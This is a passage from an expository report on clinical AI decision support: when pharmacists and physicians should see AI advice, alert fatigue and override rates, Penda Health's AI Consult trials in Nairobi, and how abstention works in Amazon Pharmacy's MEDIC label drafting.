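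The loss was therefore only about 2 points larger when the AI interrupted with a mistake than when it showed the same mistake from the start (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.83). The comparison is also not fully randomised, because pharmacists' own answers determined when the AI interrupted them, so Kim and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

Trust moved up or down by an average of 15.78 points after an interruption, compared with 6.13 when advice was visible from the start, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of interrupting. The AI was wrong in about 81% of the interruptions, because pharmacists were usually right when the two disagreed, and in only about 18% of the checks with advice from the start. Mistakes moved trust far more than successes did, so the interruptions were bound to produce larger swings. Across the whole block with interruptions, including the checks without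 one, the average movement was 5.60 points.

When the AI correctly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted a misfill, trust rose by only 2.75 points. One false challenge lowered trust by as much as six or seven of these correct challenges raised it.

The paper measures only trust, so it cannot show which design let fewer misfills through. Kim and colleagues leave the eye-tracking results to a companion manuscript and do not report how often pharmacists changed their answers. Syfrah reproduces a registry entry that matches the trial's site, dates and design, and it lists decision accuracy and reaction time among the main outcomes. Those results matter more than the trust ratings, because trust ratings in the histogram trial were a poor guide to what pharmacists did.

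### What pharmacists decided before the AI interrupted

The published counts do reveal the pharmacists' first answers in the block with interruptions, because the researchers sorted the checks by whether the pharmacist and the AI agreed. The paper appears to print the counts for the AI's two kinds of mistake the wrong way round, as its averages only add up when the counts are exchanged. With that correction, they look like this:

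| Pills in the vial | AI's verdict | Pharmacist's first answer right | Pharmacist's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill | Reject (right) | 950 | 95 |
| Misfill | Accept (wrong) | 68 | 22 |
| Right fill | Accept (right) | 2,742 | 99 |
| Right fill | Reject (wrong) | 769 | 29 |

Before seeing any advice, pharmacists rejected 1,018 of 1,135 misfills, or 89.7%. Unaided pharmacists in the histogram trial caught well below that, 81.2%, which strengthens the suspicion that the photographs they checked were unusually hard. The percentages are approximate because the counts leave out about 5% of checks, partly because the researchers excluded extreme changes in trust.

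The table also shows that pharmacists and the AI tended to miss the same misfills. Pharmacists missed 9% of the misfills that the AI caught (95 of 1,045) but 24% of those it missed (22 of 90). If their errors were independent, the two rates would be about the same. The 90 decisions probably involve only a few different pairs of pills, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But in those 22 checks, a system that interrupts only when the pharmacist and the AI disagree would not have stopped the misfill.

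### Three experiments that seem to disagree

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) provides the main support for giving advice later. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases, and received AI advice alongside the clinical information, after making a first diagnosis, or not at all. They did best with later advice and worst with none. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Thinking aloud may have encouraged careful reasoning, so physicians working silently in a busy clinic might not gain as much.

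Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it after giving provisional answers. Accuracy was 91% with advice first and 90% with advice second. The difference was not statistically significant, although Kim and colleagues cite the experiment as showing better performance with advice first. Accuracy is also a weak measure of performance on this task, because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present and a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

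The experiment is better evidence about how timing changes reliance. A red triangle marked any finding to which the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who had advice from the start marked 20% of findings just below that threshold as present, and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who got advice later, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence hardly differed across the threshold, but the triangle had a much larger effect on radiologists who saw it from the start. On findings where the researchers expected the most agreement among radiologists, radiologists with early advice were slightly more accurate than those with later advice when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

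Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice made almost no use of it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for radiologists who received the advice early. A disagreement that leads to a second human opinion can be useful even if the clinician does not trust the AI.

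In the third experiment, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 gave their own answers first. The study ran in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

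| Experiment | AI alone | No AI advice | Advice first | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, physicians | | Worst | Middle | Best |
| Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists | 94% | Not tested | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, physicians | 87% | 75% | 85% | 82% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders in the last row could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient. This is the best evidence for showing advice first, though the researchers call the whole trial exploratory.

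The later advice in this trial was also less independent of the physician's judgment than intended. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them when producing its own diagnoses. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had answered first. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's answers. The trial may therefore have underestimated what later advice could do, since a second opinion adds little when it repeats the first.

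### Why the order helps in some tasks and not others

The effort of revising an answer probably explains part of the disagreement. The veterinary radiologists had to reopen a finished review of 33 findings, and their only prompt to do so was a confidence figure and perhaps a triangle. Everett and colleagues required physicians to revise or keep their answers and gave them a table comparing both sets of diagnoses, with a critique of each. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians improved their decisions on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. People who have answered first will evidently change their minds if the system makes it easy and gives them reasons.

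How often the AI is right also matters. Suppose that a clinician and an AI disagree 100 times and that one of them is right each time. With early advice, the clinician follows the AI in 70% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With later advice, these figures fall to 50% and 10%. The clinician is now much better at resisting bad advice, but the total number of right answers depends on the AI:

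| | Right answers with early advice | Right answers with later advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 of 100 disagreements | 56 + 12 = 68 | 40 + 18 = 58 |
| AI right in 50 of 100 disagreements | 35 + 30 = 65 | 25 + 45 = 70 |

In the first row, later advice prevents 6 errors caused by following the AI and adds 16 caused by ignoring it. This reduces harm overall only if following a bad recommendation does nearly three times as much harm as missing a good one, which may be true of a tenfold overdose but not of most advice. As models improve, asking clinicians to answer first is more likely to lower accuracy unless they also become more willing to change their answers.

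Case difficulty and clinician expertise also affect which order works better. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Advice given after their own diagnosis helped in cases of medium difficulty by making them reflect. In difficult cases it could make them do worse, because they resisted contradiction that threatened their standing as experts. Early advice provoked less resistance but risked automation bias in simpler tasks. If pharmacists react the same way, the order that works for a routine dose may fail for a complicated patient.

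### Product verification

For product verification, it is probably best for the AI to interrupt only when it disagrees with the pharmacist. The pharmacist already has to click "accept" or "reject", so asking for a first answer adds no work. Reconsidering that answer means looking at two photographs again, which takes seconds. Pharmacists also cannot look at the AI's green boxes first and then skim the pills.

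The earlier example of 10,000 fills, with 1.5% misfills and an AI that is wrong 1.5% of the time, gives a rough idea of the burden. Using the pharmacists' first answers from the table above:

useful challenges to an approval: 147.75 × (95 ÷ 1,045) ≈ 13

false challenges to an approval: 147.75 × (769 ÷ 798) ≈ 142

A pharmacy that fills 1,300 prescriptions a week would see about 20 of these challenges, and fewer than two would be justified. If each recheck takes about 9 seconds, the false ones would take only 22 minutes per 10,000 fills. The larger danger is that pharmacists will learn to click "confirm" without looking.

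The same AI would seem much more reliable if its advice were visible from the start. Half of its recommendations to reject would be right (147.75 of 295.5). When it responds only after the pharmacist's decision, about 1 in 12 of its challenges to an approval is right, because pharmacists have already caught most of the misfills. Managers should explain this to staff, who could otherwise conclude that the software is broken. Each challenge should also name the mismatch and give details such as the expected imprint, so that the pharmacist has something specific to check.

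Challenges to a rejection need more caution. They would mostly be right and save unnecessary refills, but a wrong one could persuade a pharmacist to release a misfill they had already caught. For a drug like methotrexate, a pharmacy might reasonably let every rejection stand until someone has inspected the actual tablets.

### A full medication review

A clinical review of a patient who takes ten medicines has no single answer to accept or reject. The AI may flag a problem that the pharmacist never considered, so showing its advice only when it disagrees with a particular decision would waste much of its value. But a long list of recommendations at the start could narrow the pharmacist's attention to the problems the AI flagged.

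It would be better for the software to show the pharmacist the weights, blood results and medicines from the start, with their dates and sources, but hold back its recommendations until the pharmacist has noted the main problems and what to do about them. The pharmacist would then see where the AI's list differed and why. For the woman on apixaban, the pharmacist would see the date of the old weight before anyone had suggested a dose. The AI should prepare its list without access to the pharmacist's notes, to avoid the copying that Everett and colleagues found.

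The comparison should come after each medicine or problem rather than at the end of the review, so that the pharmacist has less to revisit. Asking pharmacists to answer before they see the AI's advice may take extra time. Among physicians who followed the instructions in the GPT-4 trial, those who answered first took about a minute and a half longer per case, on cases that lasted 10 to 12 minutes. A pharmacy could limit this step to high-risk medicines and complicated patients. Urgent warnings, such as a severe allergy to a drug that a nurse is about to give, should appear immediately.

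This proposal goes beyond the evidence, because none of these experiments had pharmacists review a patient's full list of medicines. The GPT-4 trial even gives some reason to expect better decisions when the AI's conclusions are shown first. A hospital could find out which order works better with its own software by randomly assigning reviews to one order or the other and testing both with planted errors.

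## Warnings, alert fatigue and patient outcomes

For decades, hospitals and pharmacies have used software that interrupts staff with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses. In some hospitals, clinicians dismiss nearly all of these warnings. A language model can read a patient's notes, so it may be able to warn more selectively. A network of clinics in Kenya has tested this on thousands of patients.

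### How a rule raises a warning

An interaction rule is a row in a table that lists two ingredients and the severity of combining them. When a doctor adds a medicine, the software looks up every pair that the new medicine forms with the others on the patient's list. A patient who takes ten medicines has 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh medicine adds ten more. Patients with the longest lists therefore set off the most warnings, although a real warning also matters most for them.

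Allergy rules compare a new prescription with the allergies in the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how this works at a large hospital in Alabama. The software warns if the doctor prescribes the recorded allergen itself, a drug from the same class (codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy) or a more distantly related drug (the water tablet furosemide for a patient allergic to the antibiotic Bactrim). Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy warnings in 2023 were for the recorded allergen itself.

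Dose rules check a prescription against limits that may depend on age, weight or kidney function. Changing a single limit can greatly change how many prescriptions are flagged. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a steroid nasal spray. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been prescribing such doses before the revision, but no rule had flagged them.

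### What an override rate measures

Clinicians override a warning when they proceed despite it. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, which used Canadian hospital records, reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication warnings in the same year. Pharmacists saw the largest share of these warnings.

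Many overrides are justified. The doctor may know that the patient took codeine last month without trouble, or may have decided that pain relief is worth some itching. In other cases, the clinician dismisses a correct and important warning without taking it in. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions against equating overrides with inattention or unsafe care. The override rate alone cannot distinguish justified overrides from inattentive or unsafe ones, especially when the harm is rare.

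Suppose that a drug combination would seriously harm 20 patients in every 100,000 prescriptions. A sensitive rule catches 19 of them but also fires on 2% of the harmless prescriptions:

true warnings: 19

false warnings: 99,980 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

share of warnings that are true: 19 ÷ 2,019 ≈ 0.9%

A doctor with perfect judgment would act on the 19 warnings and override the other 2,000, an override rate of 99.1%, while a doctor who dismissed every warning unread would have a rate of 100%. As with the pharmacist who approves everything, it is hard to tell from the log whether the doctor was careful.

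Comparing override rates by the severity of the possible reaction is more informative. In Alabama the rates barely differed, with prescribers overriding 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false warnings and override them with a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Many of those overrides were probably still harmless, because in 52% of the warnings the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded.

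Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings because most of them have proved irrelevant. Clinicians who get used to dismissing 2,000 false warnings may also dismiss the 19 true ones. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with six times the risk of an adverse drug event. The number of warnings also seems to matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 warnings a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more warnings, than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more warnings may also have had sicker patients and busier shifts, so the warnings may not be the whole cause.

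### Ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy is to delete warnings that protect nobody. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that asked its doctors which warnings they found most problematic. Their top choice was a notice that pharmacists would no longer check prescriptions that day, followed by a warning that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions with more than seven drugs. The hospital removed two types of warning that it judged unimportant for safety. Most warnings are harder to remove because they would eventually help someone.

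Another approach is to match the force of a warning to the severity of the problem. The Shanghai hospital uses three levels: a reminder only informs the doctor, a warning requires a change or a written reason, and a mandatory alert blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it. In 2024 the hospital stopped 1.0% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 96.9% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. These figures mostly reflect how hard the software made it to proceed, so they are weak evidence that doctors recognised the more serious errors.

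The Shanghai system also shows how tiering can weaken human review. When a doctor gives a reason for ignoring a middle-level warning, the software sends the prescription to a pharmacist if one is online. If the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds, perhaps because they are on the phone, the prescription goes through as if they had approved it. Only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions reached a pharmacist, and 295 of those timed out.

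Warnings can also appear on the screen without interrupting the doctor. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, tested this in 2022 with about 1,700 doctors who used HealthPlix, India's largest electronic prescribing platform. For doctors in the treatment group, a drug's name turned light red if it had a major interaction with another on the prescription, and a line at the bottom of the screen named the pair. Doctors could ignore both prompts. Over a month, the prompts reduced interacting pairs by 8.6%. The analysis covered 2.81 million prescriptions, including those from the baseline period. Some of the reduction came from prescriptions that doctors had not corrected, which suggests that they learned to avoid certain pairs.

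That is a real improvement from a very mild intervention, but more than 90% of the flagged pairs remained. Doctors in the treatment group had averaged 2.16 a day, and the prompts prevented about 0.19 a day. The control group received no warnings, so the experiment does not show whether quiet prompts work better than pop-ups.

Software can also use more of the patient's record. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of one system's warnings were correct about the medicines, but many were irrelevant to the patient. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings because the patient had received the drug before. The upper figure is too high because it includes patients who received the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy, and for some of them that dose may have caused the reaction. Even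 the 52% assumes that patients who received the drug tolerated it.

Clinicians seem to consider patient-specific warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken a drug of this kind before, but about 4% when the patient had not. This difference looks much more like judgment than habit, although the genetic warnings were also rarer and newer than ordinary ones.

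### What a filter may hide

Machine learning can use past cases to estimate which warnings matter. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared its rule-based system with MedAware, a machine-learning product. MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer warnings, and they were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last two figures are probably rates per warning. If so, MedAware produced about 5% as many relevant warnings in total (5 ÷ 100) and about 8% as many prescribing changes.

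Some of the lost warnings may have been repeats, and some of the lost changes may not have mattered. But a quieter system may miss errors that the old one caught, and catch others that the old one missed. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's warnings. These differences are a reason to keep a short list of fixed rules for the most dangerous errors, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis, alongside any filter that learns from data.

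Suppose a filter removes nine in ten of the 2,000 false warnings in the earlier example but also hides 2 of the 19 true ones. Doctors now see 17 true warnings among 217, or about 1 in 13. If they acted on 30% of the true warnings before, they prevented harm to about 6 patients. To do as well with the filter, they would have to act on only 34% of the remaining 17. The filter is therefore likely to help overall, but doctors lose the chance to act on the two warnings it hides. Nobody will notice those missed warnings unless the hospital logs suppressed warnings and reviews a sample.

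Pharmacists can instead screen warnings before they reach doctors, which spares doctors many incorrect warnings but leaves pharmacists to sort through them. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a system called PharmaCheck, in which pharmacists' screening raised the share of correct warnings from 20.1% to 71%. The hybrid system also sends its warnings to pharmacists, and between 13.6% and 57.1% of those warnings were correct. It flagged 18.9% to 32.1% of the cases it checked. At those rates, pharmacists at a pharmacy with 1,300 prescriptions a week would have roughly 250 to 420 warnings to review.

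Language models can read free text that rules ignore, such as a note that a patient's "allergy" was an upset stomach, but they still raise false alarms. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, planted 91 errors in 40 written cases and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an alternative to rules. In initial testing, only about a third of the problems it flagged were real. Pharmacists found 61% of the errors with its help and 46% without, though the difference was not statistically significant. They found fewer of the dosing errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Newer models would probably do better, but a study with six pharmacists and 40 invented patients cannot show how a stream of such warnings affects people at work.

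### AI Consult's green, yellow and red

The fullest test of language-model warnings in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. Each time the officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the patient's identity removed. The officer therefore writes down a judgment before any advice appears.

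*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the three possible responses. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow ringing bell signals moderate concerns, which the officer may open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

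Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of a yellow warning from AI Consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The warning was about his raised heart rate and included an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

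A language model doesn't need a rule for that combination of findings, but someone still has to decide how serious a problem must be to trigger a red alert. Penda did this in the model's instructions, with written examples of each colour, such as missing vital signs for red. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. In one early fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which set off another red alert.

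### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinical officers. The study covered a reported 39,849 visits, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the AI. In the main part of the study, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

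Errors were common both with and without the AI, which the relative figures don't show. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the figures are about 35% and 29%. Many of these errors were probably debatable, because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only a little better than chance on whether it contained an error.

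The colours did carry information. This table shows how often the physicians found an error, according to the AI's last response on that part of the visit:

| AI's last response | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Treatment plans that ended on red were clearly worse than those that ended on green, but raters still found an error in a third of the green ones. An officer who took the green tick as proof that a plan was safe would be badly misled. The tick was meant to let officers carry on, because in testing they had waited to see whether a warning was coming.

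At first, officers often left red alerts unresolved. Over the first month, when Penda offered training but little encouragement, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed officers how their handling of red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed near 40% in a comparison group, where the software ran silently and officers could not see the alerts. A hospital could use the same method to test a warning before showing it to staff.

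Officers with AI Consult also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others. Korom and colleagues found that these officers wrote longer notes too, which matters because the raters saw only the notes. An officer who had always asked about vomiting but only now wrote down the answer would have looked like a better clinician. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for Penda, so an outside trial with patients' health as its main outcome was the natural next step.

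### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and used a later release of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided what counted as a failure.

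Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure with AI Consult was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result shows a clear difference, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult and the adjusted odds of failure were lower.

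This can happen when the groups attend different clinics. In the invented example below, AI cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics, but half of the AI patients attend clinic A, where failures are common, compared with a quarter of the others:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
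| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

The real groups were just as lopsided, because the researchers randomised officers without balancing them by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a recorded failure, the raw comparison made the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and on about six officers per clinic, a few of whom could have been unusually good or bad. The AI group also lost 61 patients to follow-up, compared with 29 in the other group. With only 196 failures in total, a few unrecorded ones could affect the result.

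Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients in the AI group had a failure, but a reader could easily take the report to mean that fewer did.

The officers' written decisions improved. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (1.25 to 2.34). The results for diagnoses and notes were similar. But the measures of actual prescribing did not change detectably. Among patients with a fever, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the AI and 79% without. Of the patients given antimalarials, 6 of 30 in the AI group and 7 of 29 in the other group had no positive test. These groups were too small to rule out a useful improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model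 cost to run.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. AI Consult may still have added a little time, because a test comparing all the consultations, not just the medians, found a small difference. Any increase was much smaller than the three extra minutes in the earlier study. The two studies may have measured time differently, and Penda had sped up the software before the trial.

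### A thousand red alerts

The trial's physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and what officers did about them. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, which together make up 92%. They rated 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The share of good warnings was far higher than with the rules in Alabama.

Officers nevertheless fully followed only 195 of the alerts (19.5%). They followed 573 in part and 232 not at all. The physicians judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 195 decisions to follow an alert fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the unjustified decisions involved alerts that officers didn't fully follow. That is 65% of the 805 alerts followed in part or not at all. Most of the unjustified decisions were therefore cases of under-reliance, which false alarms can't explain.

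The physicians may have been too harsh. They worked from the records, and an officer might have known that the patient could not pay for a test or had refused one. They also rated the AI's advice as well as the officer's response to it, so the advice may have influenced what they judged to be right. But some of the alerts probably came too late to be useful. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up visits after patients had gone to collect their medicines, and it is awkward for officers to call patients back and change a plan they have just explained. The trial also added no incentives to use the AI, whereas in the earlier study coaching roughly halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts.

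Better compliance would also cause some harm, since some advice is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu's team reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers were using an earlier version of AI Consult. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the revised notes removed a risk that had been in the officer's first version. Officers left the notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they evidently weren't accepting everything, but they were poor at rejecting harmful advice. Coaching officers to follow alerts more often would help only if they also learned which ones to reject.

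The 1,000 alerts also leave out every problem the AI failed to flag. A system could score 92% on this test by raising red alerts only for obvious problems and missing everything else. To find those misses, physicians would have to review visits that ended on green, as they did in the 2025 study.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients

Process measures record what clinicians did, such as whether a treatment plan followed guidelines, while outcome measures record what happened to the patient. Process measures are quicker to collect and usually need far fewer patients, but they are useful only if the process affects the outcome.

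In primary care, the link between clinicians' decisions and patient outcomes is often weak. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up on their own. A child with a cold will usually be well in two weeks with or without an antibiotic. Prescribing one needlessly is still an error, but it mostly costs money, causes side effects and encourages resistant bacteria.

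If AI Consult prevented treatment errors at the rate in the 2025 study, it would prevent about 72 errors per 1,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. For AI Consult to achieve that reduction, about one in seven of the prevented errors would otherwise have had to cause a failure within 14 days. The trial's best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and a trial of the same design would need roughly 32,000 patients to detect a difference of that size reliably. The researchers estimated that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000.

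Other benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose officer had diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked signs of anaemia in a blood test. AI Consult flagged them, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Treating it may help the patient a lot over several months without changing what the patient reports in a phone call on day 14.

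The AI may instead have improved the notes more than the care. Officers in the trial could copy its suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading text written by GPT-4o. The unchanged prescribing measures fit this explanation, but small samples would explain them just as well. Comparing treatment plans with what the pharmacy dispensed would help to settle the question, because a patient may still receive an antibiotic that the plan said to withhold.

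Outcome measures can mislead too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected an antibiotic may have looked for one elsewhere after the officer rightly refused. Judging officers by how many patients went elsewhere would reward inappropriate prescribing.

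In the Indian experiment, quiet prompts also improved prescribing without a demonstrated benefit to patients. Shao and colleagues estimate that the prompts could save 134 lives a year, but they calculated this from the fall in interacting prescriptions, and the rate at which patients returned to the clinic did not change. Many listed interactions harm few of the people who take both drugs, so the number of interacting pairs prescribed is only a rough guide to harm.

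A few errors are linked closely enough to patient harm that a process measure is sufficient. A pharmacy that stops an order for daily methotrexate in a patient with arthritis can call it a success without waiting for blood counts. It would learn more about its warnings by counting how many such errors they stopped and how many got past them than by counting overrides.

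## Language models that draft and review prescriptions

AI Consult comments on a plan that a clinician has already written. A language model can also draft text, such as the directions on a pharmacy label, or review everything a patient takes and propose changes. The clinician then has to judge the model's finished work. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the clinician and the AI together make fewer mistakes than either would alone, and whether the AI stops when it is likely to be wrong.

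### Complementarity and abstention

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone. To measure it, researchers need three results on comparable cases:

complementarity = accuracy of the team − accuracy of the better of the two alone

A trial that only compares clinicians with and without AI can't show complementarity, because a team can do better than the clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

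A system abstains when it declines to answer a case and passes it to a person. Its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases need to be reported together, because a system could reach a tiny error rate by answering only the easiest cases. Patients are affected by total errors, including the mistakes people make on the cases passed to them.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 prescriptions are simple and 200 are complicated, and that the AI is better at the simple ones and the pharmacist at the complicated ones:

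| | Errors on 800 simple | Errors on 200 complicated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Pharmacist alone | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| AI answers the simple ones and passes on the rest | 8 | 10 | 18 |

If the AI answers 80% of prescriptions and gets 1% of those wrong, it and the pharmacist together make fewer errors than either would alone, even though neither checks the other's work. But the AI has to identify the complicated cases and refer them to the pharmacist. If it referred 200 prescriptions at random, the total would be about 29 errors, slightly more than if the AI handled them all.

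### How MEDIC drafts a label

MEDIC, the system that Amazon Pharmacy tried at data entry, is the best-documented example of abstention in a pharmacy. Pais and colleagues published it in April 2024. Its language model, DistilBERT, was small and old even then, and it only labels the parts of what the prescriber wrote, without writing the directions itself.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 20 mg of methotrexate a week as 2.5 mg tablets and types "tk 8 tabs po q wk for RA". MEDIC would handle this in three stages:

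1. Normalisation. Hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge expand abbreviations and fix spelling, which gives "take 8 tablets by mouth every week for rheumatoid arthritis".
2. Extraction. DistilBERT labels "take" as the verb, "8 tablets" as the dose, "by mouth" as the route, "every week" as the frequency and the rest as extra information.
3. Assembly. The software puts the parts in a standard order. If a required part is missing, it looks for the value in a catalogue of medicines.

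The technician then sees a suggested label, "Take 8 tablets by mouth every week for rheumatoid arthritis." Five fixed rules, which Pais and colleagues call guardrails, can stop MEDIC from making a suggestion:

- An extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet.
- There are several values for one part, such as "4 tablets in the morning and 4 at night".
- There is a dose but no verb, for a medicine that needs one.
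- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

If the doctor had left out "q wk" (every week), the rule about frequency would have stopped MEDIC, and the technician would have had to deal with the missing frequency. A model that writes whole sentences might have added "daily" because many tablets are taken that way, and taking this one daily could be fatal.

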